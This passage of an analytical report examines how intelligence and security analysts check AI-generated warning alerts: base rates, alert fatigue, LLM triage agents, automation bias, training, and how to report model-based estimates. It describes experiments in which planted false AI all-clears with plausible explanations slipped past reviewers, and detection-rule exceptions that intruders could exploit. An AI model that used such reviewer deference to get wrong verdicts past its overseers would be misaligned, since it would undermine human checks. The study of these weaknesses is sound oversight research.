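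Lower scores are better. In the example, always forecasting 0 percent scores 0.0100 and always forecasting 1 percent scores 0.0099. The scores are this close because the event is rare, and the same happens in forecasts of conflict deaths.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tried to avoid this problem by giving true and false alerts equal weight in the score, however few the true ones are. With this weighting, a forecaster who can't tell true alerts from false ones scores best by giving every alert a 50 percent probability, even where only 1 percent are true. A good score therefore shows that a system separates true alerts from false ones, but not that an agency can compare the system's probabilities with $C/L$, as the cost rule requires.

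Rare events also make calibration hard to verify. If a model gives each of 1,000 site-days a 1 percent chance of attack, the expected number of attacks is ten, but chance could easily produce four or sixteen. There will never be enough invasions of one state by another to check calibration, so a figure of 2 percent may mean little more than "higher than usual". Calibration also gets worse when conditions change. If attacks became three times as common while recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, an alert at the low threshold would mean a 33 percent chance of attack instead of 14 percent. A model that still reported 14 percent would greatly understate the increased risk.

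### Alert fatigue

These calculations assume that analysts give later alerts the same attention and trust as earlier ones. Alert fatigue is the loss of that attention and trust when there are too many alerts and most are false. Ndichu and colleagues define it by the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the false-positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A team has a problem when any of these measures exceeds what the team can tolerate.

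Fatigue can cancel the benefit of a low threshold. At that setting, analysts in the example see about six false alerts for each real one. If this led them to dismiss a quarter of the real ones, they would find 219 attacks, the same number that attentive analysts would find at the high threshold, while doing 3.6 times the work. Nobody knows whether a quarter is realistic for military analysts. *Cry Wolf* cites earlier research in which rare true events and frequent false alarms reduced operators' performance, so it is at least plausible that false alerts would lead analysts to dismiss some real ones.

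Most of the recent figures come from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alerts logged between 2018 and 2022 by one such centre at an American supercomputing facility. The centre had nine staff and received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Even on the quietest day, all nine checking alerts for eight hours would have had under 11 seconds for each, though software has blocked some of the traffic automatically since 2020. Nine is within the most common range for team size, which Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) found to be two to ten people. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which argues for AI assistance and was sponsored by a company called TandemTrace, correctly calculates that 4,500 alerts a day, at ten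 minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 analysts.

Those alert volumes are a poor guide to military warning, where a team could easily receive fewer than the six or so alerts a day that the invented system raises. The reasons for false alerts are more likely to apply. Yang and colleagues linked only 0.01 percent of the alerts to attacks that succeeded. Another 49 percent were "benign triggers", in which the activity matched the software's rule but had a legitimate explanation. At least 27 percent came from attacks that failed. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, reports a similar pattern, with practitioners attributing most of their false positives to benign triggers.

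A warning analyst would recognise both kinds of alert. Loaded flatcars may be going to an announced exercise, or a government may have planned an attack and then called it off. Counting failed attacks as true alerts would raise the centre's precision from 0.01 percent to more than 27 percent with no change to the software. An agency therefore has to decide what counts as a false alert before it compares two models, and it should probably count cancelled attacks separately from exercises.

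The centre's records also show that network alerts could not have revealed four of the eleven successful attacks in those four years, whatever the threshold. If an attack leaves no trace in the data, lowering the threshold only adds false alerts.

### How exceptions accumulate

Analysts who are tired of a noisy alert can write an exception to suppress it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules for computer networks. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An exception had about an 87 percent chance of still being in force three years after it was added. Adding an exception is quick, but before removing one, somebody has to find out why it was added and whether the reason still holds.

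Enemies can use such gaps. Among exceptions that named a file location, an intruder without special privileges could satisfy 64 percent by choosing a suitable file name. The military equivalent might be an instruction to ignore trains at a certain yard on Tuesdays because a supply train always comes then. An enemy who noticed would move tanks on Tuesdays. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied a shared rule collection, so their percentages don't describe any single security team, let alone an intelligence agency. But people tired of false alerts have the same incentive everywhere to add exceptions and forget them, and giving every exception an expiry date would take little effort.

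### Software that makes the first check

Another way to spare analysts is to let software investigate each alert first, which lowers $C$. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of setting up a language model to search computer logs and then either close an alert or pass it to an analyst. On 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack, each missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. Recalls multiply when one filter follows another, so at the low threshold even the best of the five would cut recall from 80 percent to about 48 percent, which is worse than using the high threshold without a language model.

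Their own system, AIDA, did far better. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides between them. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts.

About 95 percent of the alerts AIDA passed on were real, but 18 percent of the alerts in the sample came from the attack, a very high base rate. With the same recall and false-positive rate, AIDA's precision would drop below half at a base rate of 1 percent, and below 1 percent at the rate Yang and colleagues measured. The sample was also unusually easy to sort. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a short script that passed on only the alerts from those rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false positives, a better result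 than AIDA's. Military analysts can't expect their alerts to separate so cleanly. The more useful finding is that the five simpler setups did poorly even on a sample this easy to sort.

### Ranked queues and daily quotas

A ranked queue removes the need for a fixed threshold. Software sorts the cases by estimated risk, and analysts work down from the top until their time runs out. Uetz and colleagues tested this on eight collections of computer security alerts. They scored each alert by simple measures, such as its official severity, how many alerts involved the same machine at about the same time, and how many different kinds of alert these included. They set the weights of the measures using seven collections and tested the ranking on the eighth, repeating this for each collection.

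In the collection with the rarest attacks, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true, and the top tenth of the queue contained 43 of them. Ranking by severity alone put an average of 28.6 there. But even with 43 true alerts in the top tenth, analysts who reviewed it would have rejected about twenty alerts for each real one.

Seven of the eight collections came from test networks or simulations in which software simulated ordinary users. No analysts took part, so the study shows that ranking can save work but doesn't measure its effect on fatigue. Much of the gain also depended on waiting, because the method uses alerts that arrive after the one it is scoring, which can delay the ranking by half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one fell from 0.92 to 0.75 on average, hardly better than the 0.72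 for ranking by severity alone. A half-hour delay doesn't matter for a forecast about the next two weeks, but it could matter a great deal to a command post that expects rockets tonight.

With a fixed daily quota, analysts work down a ranked list of sites and stop after a set number. If analysts in the 100-site example checked the six riskiest sites every day, they would make 2,190 checks a year, slightly more than at the low threshold, and their supervisor could plan shifts around a steady load. But attacks tend to cluster, so a strict quota fails on the day when warning matters most. On most days the sixth site might have a 0.3 percent probability of attack, and checking it would be nearly a waste of time. On the eve of an offensive, the probability might be 15 percent even at the twentieth site, which nobody would check.

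A sensible compromise is to plan with the quota but let the cost rule override it. Analysts would stop early when the next site falls below $C/L$, and the supervisor would call in more people if the quota runs out while sites are still well above that threshold. This requires having more people available. When attackers broke into the British outsourcing company Capita in 2023, the company's software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. Capita took 58 hours to respond properly, against a target of one hour, according to *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), an announcement by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita 14 million over 2023 data breach* adds that Capita apparently had one analyst on each shift.

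## Checking an alert without deferring to the machine

Even a prompt check adds little if the analyst opens the alert, sees the model's number and agrees with it. Half an hour of checking helps only if the analyst brings evidence or reasoning that the model lacked, and people do this less reliably once they have seen a machine's answer.

### From a first view to a decision

Take the rail yard again, where a model put the probability of an attack within two weeks at 12 percent.

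The analyst first records a view without the model's help. The screen shows the image and recent reports from that stretch of border, but withholds the 12 percent until the analyst has typed an estimate and a sentence of reasons. Suppose the analyst writes 4 percent, because the army across the border exercises every autumn. Without that written figure, nobody could later tell how far the model had moved the analyst. Researchers who study advice call this movement the weight of advice:

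$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If an analyst goes from 4 to 10 percent after seeing the model's 12, they have moved 6 of the 8 points toward the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the model, and 1 means adopting its number. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate, though people on average move only about 30 percent of the way. An agency with a few hundred of these weights could see whether its analysts rely on the model more than the model's record justifies.

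Next, the analyst reads the reports behind the alert to check whether the vehicles on the flatcars are armoured or the software misread snowploughs under tarpaulins. If there are three reports of call-ups, the analyst also checks whether all three copy one social media post. A model that counts the copies separately will overstate the odds, much as Moscow did with its reports of lit windows.

The analyst then looks for an independent source, meaning one that could not be wrong for the same reason. A second photograph of the yard would confirm that the flatcars are there, but it would not show whether the tanks on them are real or dummies. Fuel deliveries are a different kind of evidence, but the model has already used them, so counting them again would inflate the estimate. A defence attaché could add new information by finding out whether the other army has announced an exercise. *How Analysts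 Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports that police analysts who use AI to help link crimes often cross-check its suggestions with their older methods. This guards against errors in the software, but not against errors in the case files that both methods use.

The fourth step is to test other explanations. The flatcars might be there for an exercise, a routine rotation of units, or a response to something the analyst's own side did. For each explanation, the analyst asks what else should be visible if it were true. Suppose ammunition trains appear before eight in ten attacks, but in only two in ten cases where a build-up like this is not followed by an attack. If the model has not already used this evidence, finding such trains multiplies the odds by four, from 12:88 to 48:88, and raises the probability to about 35 percent. Looking for them and finding none lowers it to about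 3 percent, as long as cloud did not hide the tracks.

Finally, the analyst confirms the alert, dismisses it with a written reason, or asks for more collection. A request for collection should specify the observation that would settle the matter and the hour by which it is needed. In the 100-site example, the model predicts attacks for the same day, so an answer the next day would be too late.

Analysts may neglect this third option when they can see an AI's answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about visual details in films and let them decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people declined 36 percent of the time without AI but only 6 percent of the time when they could consult a chatbot, although the researchers had picked questions that it nearly always got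 wrong. Money helped only a little in a later experiment, which paid people ten cents for a right answer and where they lost ten for a wrong one. They answered "I don't know" 8 percent of the time with AI available and 41 percent of the time without it.

Film trivia is very different from military warning, and requesting another satellite pass takes more effort than skipping a question. But if a ready answer makes people less likely to notice that they don't know, a form that offers only "confirm" and "dismiss" will make the problem worse.

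### What a check does to precision and recall

Suppose two analysts each check a year of alerts from the 100-site system at the low threshold. The careful analyst confirms 90 percent of the true alerts and dismisses 80 percent of the false ones. The compliant analyst confirms 99 percent of the true alerts but dismisses only 20 percent of the false ones.

| | No check | Careful analyst | Compliant analyst |
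| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True alerts passed on | 292 | 263 | 289 |
| False alerts passed on | about 1,807 | about 361 | about 1,445 |
| Precision | about 14% | about 42% | about 17% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% | about 79% |

The careful analyst's confirmation multiplies the odds of attack by 4.5 (90 divided by 20), while the compliant analyst's multiplies them by only 1.24. Both spend 2.9 hours a day checking alerts if they use the full half-hour for each.

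The careful analyst passes on about as many false alerts as the high threshold would without checking, but 44 more true ones. The compliant analyst's hours of checking achieve almost nothing. Yet that analyst wrongly dismisses only three real alerts a year, compared with 29 for the careful one. If superiors investigate every dismissed alert that turns out to be real but never ask about the false ones that analysts passed on, they will teach them to be compliant.

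The rates assumed for the careful analyst are probably generous. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial in which 167 professional security analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Those without AI recognised 82 percent of the malicious emails and 65 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates, an analyst's check in the 100-site example would raise precision only to about 27 percent and reduce recall to 66 percent. Emails differ from rail yards, so an agency can learn its own analysts' rates only by measuring them.

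### Attacks without an alert

An analyst who sees only alerts can't raise recall above 80 percent. The other 73 attacks are among the roughly 34,400 site-days without an alert, and each correct alert the analyst dismisses lowers recall further.

One remedy is to add a random sample of unflagged cases to the queue. If analysts in the example checked ten a day, they would review 3,650 a year and find about eight attacks. Each sampled case represents about 9.4 unflagged ones, so eight finds would suggest about 75 misses in all. That estimate is rough, because chance could easily produce three finds or thirteen, which would put the model's estimated recall at 91 or 70 percent. The sampling would also take five hours a day, more than reviewing the alerts takes. An agency could save time by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more common, and weighting the results to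 correct for it.

Analysts can use a quicker method for actual attacks, because an attack eventually becomes known whether or not anyone predicted it. They can go back to each of the 73, review the information available that morning and judge whether a person would have seen the attack coming. This takes about 37 hours a year. Hindsight will make some of the signs look clearer than they were at the time. Random sampling is essential for misses that leave no trace, such as a missile launcher in an image that software ranked nine-thousandth, or preparations for an attack that a government then called off.

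Bono draws the opposite conclusion from the Microsoft trial. The AI agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so the researchers planted errors. Each analyst's queue of 25 included one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared, with a plausible reason attached. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed this email 46 percent of the time, while those who worked without AI missed it 17 percent of the time. Bono argues that people will mostly agree with an all-clear anyway, so the software should close those cases without showing them to analysts, as Microsoft's product already does.

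But the 17 percent shows that analysts catch most of these errors when no machine has told them the answer. A better remedy is to show analysts the email without the machine's verdict. Sampled cases should be mixed in with the alerts and look just like them. The comparison is slightly imperfect because analysts with AI always saw the planted email among the last twenty in the queue, when they may have been tired, while the others could see it at any point. It is still the most direct evidence here on how a false all-clear affects professionals.

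### Automation bias and the rejection of good advice

Automation bias can lead an analyst to act on a wrong alert (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

Deferring to automated systems and rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification led to two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) partly blame an established practice of deferring to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but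 the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice in a military task. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. They gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or switch.

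Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners tend to distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot strike a better balance.

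The data support this only in part. The curve includes switches from wrong answers to right ones, so it measures reliance on advice, whether or not the reliance was a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Very few participants were experts on AI, and only 25 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

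In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI contradicted their first answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the comparison group did, in 44.4 percent of trials compared with 45.1 percent.

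The cadets rejected good advice about eleven times as often as they accepted bad advice. Warnings about over-reliance on AI could make rejecting good advice even more common. The cadets may have been sticking to their first answer rather than distrusting machines, because they switched about as rarely when the advice came from a human analyst.

The comparison with the public has its own weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022, and cadets did much better in the practice rounds (77 percent correct, compared with 52 percent for the public). The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they can't show that military training caused it. They also didn't test errors of omission, which matter more when software decides what analysts see.

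Expertise doesn't remove automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but about 7 percent of the time it led them to replace a correct first estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

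A more accurate model may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen fifty correct alerts in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

Hurried approval may be the fault of commanders rather than the person who approves. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a 2025 commentary from a British defence think tank, describes Israeli personnel who often approved targets from a system called Lavender after 20 seconds, and attributes this partly to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders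 set that level, retraining the people who apply it won't change the outcome.

### Loss of skill

Analysts who spend all year checking alerts get little practice at finding signs of attack in raw reporting. They may also lose their sense of what an ordinary day looks like. In the 100-site example, one in seven of the alerts they check precedes an attack, compared with one in a hundred of all site-days, and they see a quiet site only when the software has flagged it.

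Less skilled people seem to rely more on advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathologists with more professional experience depended less on the AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round right switched their answers 18 percent of the time when AI advised them, while those who got none right switched more than 25 percent of the time. If checking alerts erodes analysts' skill, they will probably defer more and so get even less practice at judging for themselves.

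None of these experiments ran long enough to observe such a decline, so its size in warning work is unknown. An agency could detect it by recording analysts' estimates before they see the model's number. If those estimates become less accurate from year to year, while the cases get no harder, the analysts are losing skill. Reviewing the blind sample of unflagged cases gives them some practice. Regular shifts without the model would give them more, and would show whether the team could cope if an enemy disabled the software.

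### Judging before or after seeing the prediction

The main argument for recording a first view is anchoring, the pull of early information on later judgements. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a number either before or after the background information for a question, then gave their own estimate. On average, the estimates of those who saw the number first were about 51 percent of the way from that number to the true value, compared with about 68 percent for those who read the background first.

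*First Impressions* (2026) found the same pattern with AI text. AI summaries affected people's ratings more when they came before user reviews than after them. The order did not change the effect of the user reviews. Both experiments are far from intelligence work, but their results are consistent, and withholding a number for a few minutes does little harm when the forecast covers two weeks.

Making an estimate before seeing the AI's reduces the AI's influence but doesn't remove it. The pathologists had already judged every image alone, yet the AI's figure influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own earlier figure did. After two weeks, they may have forgotten their first estimates. An analyst whose own estimate is still on the screen might resist the model's influence better, or might defend the estimate out of stubbornness, as the cadets perhaps did. *ContextBuddy* (Singh,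 Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for security analysts, cites research in which delaying the advice reduced over-reliance but could lead people, particularly experienced analysts, to use it too little.

Another limit of hiding the number is that, if the queue contains only alerts, analysts still know the model flagged every case. The random sample helps here too. It mixes ten unflagged cases a day with about six alerts, so an analyst who opens a case can't assume that the software found anything unusual.

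### Explanations and stated uncertainty

An explanation is useful when the analyst can use it to decide which evidence to check. One common method, SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs. For the rail yard, it might break down an estimate of 12 percent into a usual level of 1 percent, plus 6 points for the flatcars, 3 for fuel deliveries and 2 for reported call-ups. The analyst would then check the flatcars first. But the flatcars would still add 6 points if the tanks on them were plywood decoys, because the figures show only how much each input moved the model's estimate.

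Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The planted errors in Bono's trial came with dangerously plausible explanations. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, the researchers reused the reason the agent had given for clearing a genuine one. The trial can't separate the effect of the reason from that of the verdict, but the explanations did not prompt enough analysts to look again.

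The same trial suggests that explanations contribute fairly little to speed. One group of analysts worked through a queue that the AI had sorted, but they didn't know the AI had sorted it and saw no verdicts. Comparing the groups, Bono attributes 78 to 87 percent of the gain in malicious emails found per minute to removing the emails that the AI judged harmless. The verdicts and explanations together account for the rest.

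Another design shows evidence without giving a verdict. Singh and colleagues' assistant suggests which information to look at. They first tested it with simulated analysts, programs trained to classify network events. The programs' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 2.5 percent on one dataset and 9 percent on another. They then tested it with 13 people who were not security analysts, showing them evidence for and against each possible type of event. Accuracy rose by 21.1 percent and the time taken fell by 24 percent.

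These results are promising but limited. They show that the assistant helped, but not that it helped because it left out the verdict. The assistant also learns from which reports earlier analysts opened. If they never opened reports on medical supplies, it won't suggest those reports, even when a new field hospital would be the best sign of an attack.

Software can also come with a statement of how reliable it is, and the cadets took this into account. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the comparable members of the public.

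Average reliability doesn't show which cases are wrong, however. Bono's analysts knew that about 5 percent of the agent's all-clears were wrong. Each queue had twenty all-clears, exactly one of them wrong, and nearly half the analysts still missed it. A calibrated probability for each case would better show them where to look, but none of these experiments tested that with warning analysts.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

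Some designs call on a person only when the software's uncertainty is high. In *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent classifies pictures from ground robots and asks a human analyst for help when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The analyst's time costs ten times as much as the machine's, which discourages frequent requests. The robots, the AI agent and the analyst are all simulated.

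The agent divides its belief among the possible classes and leaves some of it unassigned as uncertainty, $u$. The analyst supplies a prior probability $a_k$ for each class $k$, and the system combines it with the agent's belief $b_k$:

$$P_k = b_k + a_k u$$

Suppose the agent assigns 0.5 to armoured vehicles and 0.1 to civilian trucks, which leaves 0.4 unassigned. An analyst who thinks trucks are three times as likely divides this 0.4 into 0.1 for armour and 0.3 for trucks. The final probabilities are 0.6 for armour and 0.4 for trucks, so the analyst has real influence. But if the agent wrongly assigns 0.93 to armour and 0.02 to trucks, only 0.05 remains. Even an analyst who is certain the vehicles are trucks could raise the probability of trucks only to 0.07, and the system wouldn't normally prompt the analyst for a judgement.

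This arrangement saves time on routine cases but offers little protection against confident errors. A tactic that looks like ordinary traffic may get a low probability and a low uncertainty, so no analyst reviews it. An agency that uses such routing therefore still needs the random sample. Wan and colleagues report that their system completed about 80 percent of its missions under heavy attack, eight times as many as the baseline. That result reflects the whole system, including its methods for detecting compromised robots and people, and doesn't isolate the benefit of asking a person when the software is unsure.

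The system also has to show analysts why it has given no prediction. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that a system may withhold advice because it is uncertain, because the task is difficult, or because the advice would add little. If a satellite feed fails and the probability is left blank, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the site is safe.

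### Training in the model's limits

There is little evidence on training analysts to work with a warning model. The closest study with real intelligence analysts covers a related skill, telling photographs from AI-generated images, which analysts may need when they open the reports behind an alert. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. Each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of generated images, and then judged 40 more. Half saw one set of images first and half saw the other, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not explain the result.

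Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4 points. Most of the gain came from analysts mistaking fewer real photographs for fakes. That is encouraging because some earlier courses had made people better at spotting fakes but more suspicious of real photographs. The study tested analysts immediately after the lesson, so it did not measure how long the improvement lasts.

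A course that teaches analysts only to distrust a warning model may lead them to confirm fewer false alerts but dismiss more real ones. Instructors should therefore measure both kinds of error and include past cases in which the model was right and the analysts overruled it.

Examples probably teach more than a written list of limitations. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg in which text-only checklists, without examples or feedback, brought no significant improvement. For the 100-site model, analysts could work through a few dozen old alerts and unflagged cases, committing to an answer on each before learning what happened. They would find out that most alerts are false, whether the model does badly under winter cloud, and what its 73 misses had in common. One general lecture on AI might even backfire, since reliance on advice in Horowitz and Kahn's survey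 was highest among people with a moderate background in AI. That is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test a course before relying on it.

Supervisors could continue the training on the job by adapting the secret test images from Wan and colleagues' simulation. They could slip old cases with known outcomes into the queue, including some that the model got wrong, and discuss the results with each analyst afterwards. They would have to withdraw every planted case before anyone outside the team could act on it. They would also have to choose new cases whenever engineers retrain the model, because the new version will make different mistakes.

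## Turning a checked alert into a warning others can trust

An analyst who has confirmed the rail-yard alert still has to convince a commander who has seen neither the image nor the model. The commander needs to know how likely an attack is, how good the evidence is, and how much of the judgement came from software, and the analyst may have one page to explain all this.

### What a warning report should contain

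US intelligence agencies have a common standard for written analysis, *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees these agencies, set the standards in 2007 and approved revisions in January 2015 and June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's website. The directive applies to every analytic product and requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods. It doesn't mention AI, but a predictive model is one of those methods.

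Suppose an informant now says that ammunition trains have reached the rail yard. If this is true, the probability of an attack within two weeks rises from 12 to about 35 percent, as in the earlier example. The analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the informant is telling the truth, and that otherwise the story is worthless. The new estimate is

$$0.6 \times 35\% + 0.4 \times 12\% \approx 26\%$$

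The warning might then read:

> An attack across the border within two weeks is unlikely, at about 25 percent, up from 12 percent yesterday. The border garrison would need three days to prepare. Confidence in this estimate is low because the increase depends on one informant, who reports ammunition trains. Satellite images show forty flatcars loaded with armoured vehicles, which we assume are not decoys. An autumn exercise could also explain them, although the other army has not announced one. A forecasting model produced the 12 percent estimate, and an analyst has checked its inputs. Engineers last tested the model in March. The estimate would rise to about 35 percent if we confirmed the informant's report, and return to 12 percent if we learned that he had invented the trains.

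Most of this follows from the ODNI directive, which tells analysts to separate information from assumptions, assess other explanations, and name indicators that would change their judgement. They must also explain how a major judgement differs from the last one they published. This rule matters more when analysts use a model, because retraining can raise its estimate from 12 to 20 percent even though nothing has moved at the border.

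The directive also specifies the terms analysts use to express probability. They choose one of two sets, and ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
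| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

These words stop readers from guessing what "a real possibility" means, but they don't suit warning well. The rail yard's original 12 percent counts as "very unlikely", and so does the 10 percent chance that Grabo thought would have been enough to disperse the fleet at Pearl Harbor. A busy commander could easily take "very unlikely" as a reason to do nothing. The terms are also so broad that they can hide a change. A risk that doubles from 21 to 42 percent stays "unlikely". The directive requires the words but doesn't forbid a number beside them, so a warning should give both, along with how much harm an attack would do and how long it would take to prepare.

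### Why probability and confidence are different

The directive uses "likelihood" to describe the event and "confidence" to describe the basis for the judgement. The 26 percent is a likelihood that takes into account everything the analyst knows, including doubts about the informant, but it doesn't show how much the estimate depends on him.

A second stretch of border has the same estimated probability of attack as the rail yard, 26 percent, but this estimate comes from 1,000 similar past cases, of which 260 ended in an attack. If those cases are independent and conditions haven't changed, the true frequency probably lies between 23 and 29 percent, and a report from one more informant would hardly change the estimate. The analyst can therefore have high confidence in this estimate and low confidence in the one for the rail yard.

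The difference affects what the commander should do. Suppose the informant's handler can find out by tomorrow whether he is telling the truth, and moving the garrison is worthwhile if the probability is above 20 percent. The commander would move it at today's 26 percent, but tomorrow's answer could reverse that decision, so waiting a day may be sensible if there is time. If the threshold were 10 percent, the commander should move the garrison now, because the probability would stay above 10 percent whatever the handler learned. At the second stretch of border, there is little reason to wait.

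ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers can confuse the two. For example, a reader could take "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely, when it may only mean that the judgment rests on little evidence.

Engineers often add to the confusion by calling a model's probability its "confidence". An image classifier might report 93 percent confidence that a shape on a flatcar is a tank. That figure is a likelihood, and it may be badly wrong if the flatcar is in snow and the classifier's training images included no such scenes. An analyst who copies it into a report as "high confidence" has substituted the model's output for a judgement about the evidence. To judge confidence, the analyst needs to know how the model performed on similar cases, how recent those cases are, and whether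 its inputs came from independent sources.

### Telling decision-makers about the model

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) studied how British analysts should tell senior officials that AI has shaped an assessment. The researchers worked for CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, which later co-wrote the review of crisis prediction by Balakrishnan and colleagues. The study was commissioned by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government.

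Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other government officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials responded to assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning classifier. The classifier's outputs were fictitious but technically plausible.

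The officials questioned the AI-based findings much more than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to corroborate the output. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. They considered an AI finding a good reason to start an investigation, but not enough by itself for a high-stakes decision. Some wanted to know how the developers had trained and tested the model, while others could hardly follow the discussion. "I know so little about AI," one said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

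This is useful evidence from people who make such decisions, but only sixteen of them took part, in one exercise. They knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. No second group saw the same assessments without any mention of AI, so the study can't measure how much the label changed the participants' behaviour. It also excluded tactical and operational decisions, and a commander with six hours to decide may be less demanding than they were.

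The people interviewed generally thought that most final reports need only state that AI had played a part. The analyst would remain responsible for understanding its error rates and reflecting them in the judgement. Hughes and colleagues thought disclosure should depend on how much AI had influenced the conclusion. Readers need to know if the assessment could not be supported without the AI's output. If AI only helped corroborate a source, a mention might clutter the report, and detail about a tool could lead readers to give it too much weight.

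The researchers recommended official guidance on where to draw this line, and a standard vocabulary for describing a model's limitations. They also proposed layered reports, with a main text anyone could read, a technical annex available on request, and the option of a short expert briefing for officials before an important decision.

Their method for summarising a model's reliability is less convincing. Analysts would receive several measures, such as precision and recall, reduce them to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and combine those two into one "statistical confidence" rating. If accuracy has its usual statistical meaning, this would work badly when attacks are rare. In the 100-site example, a model that never raises an alert is 99 percent accurate and perfectly consistent, so it would get an excellent rating. A commander would learn more from a plain sentence such as "About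 one in seven of this model's alerts comes before an attack, and it misses one attack in five."

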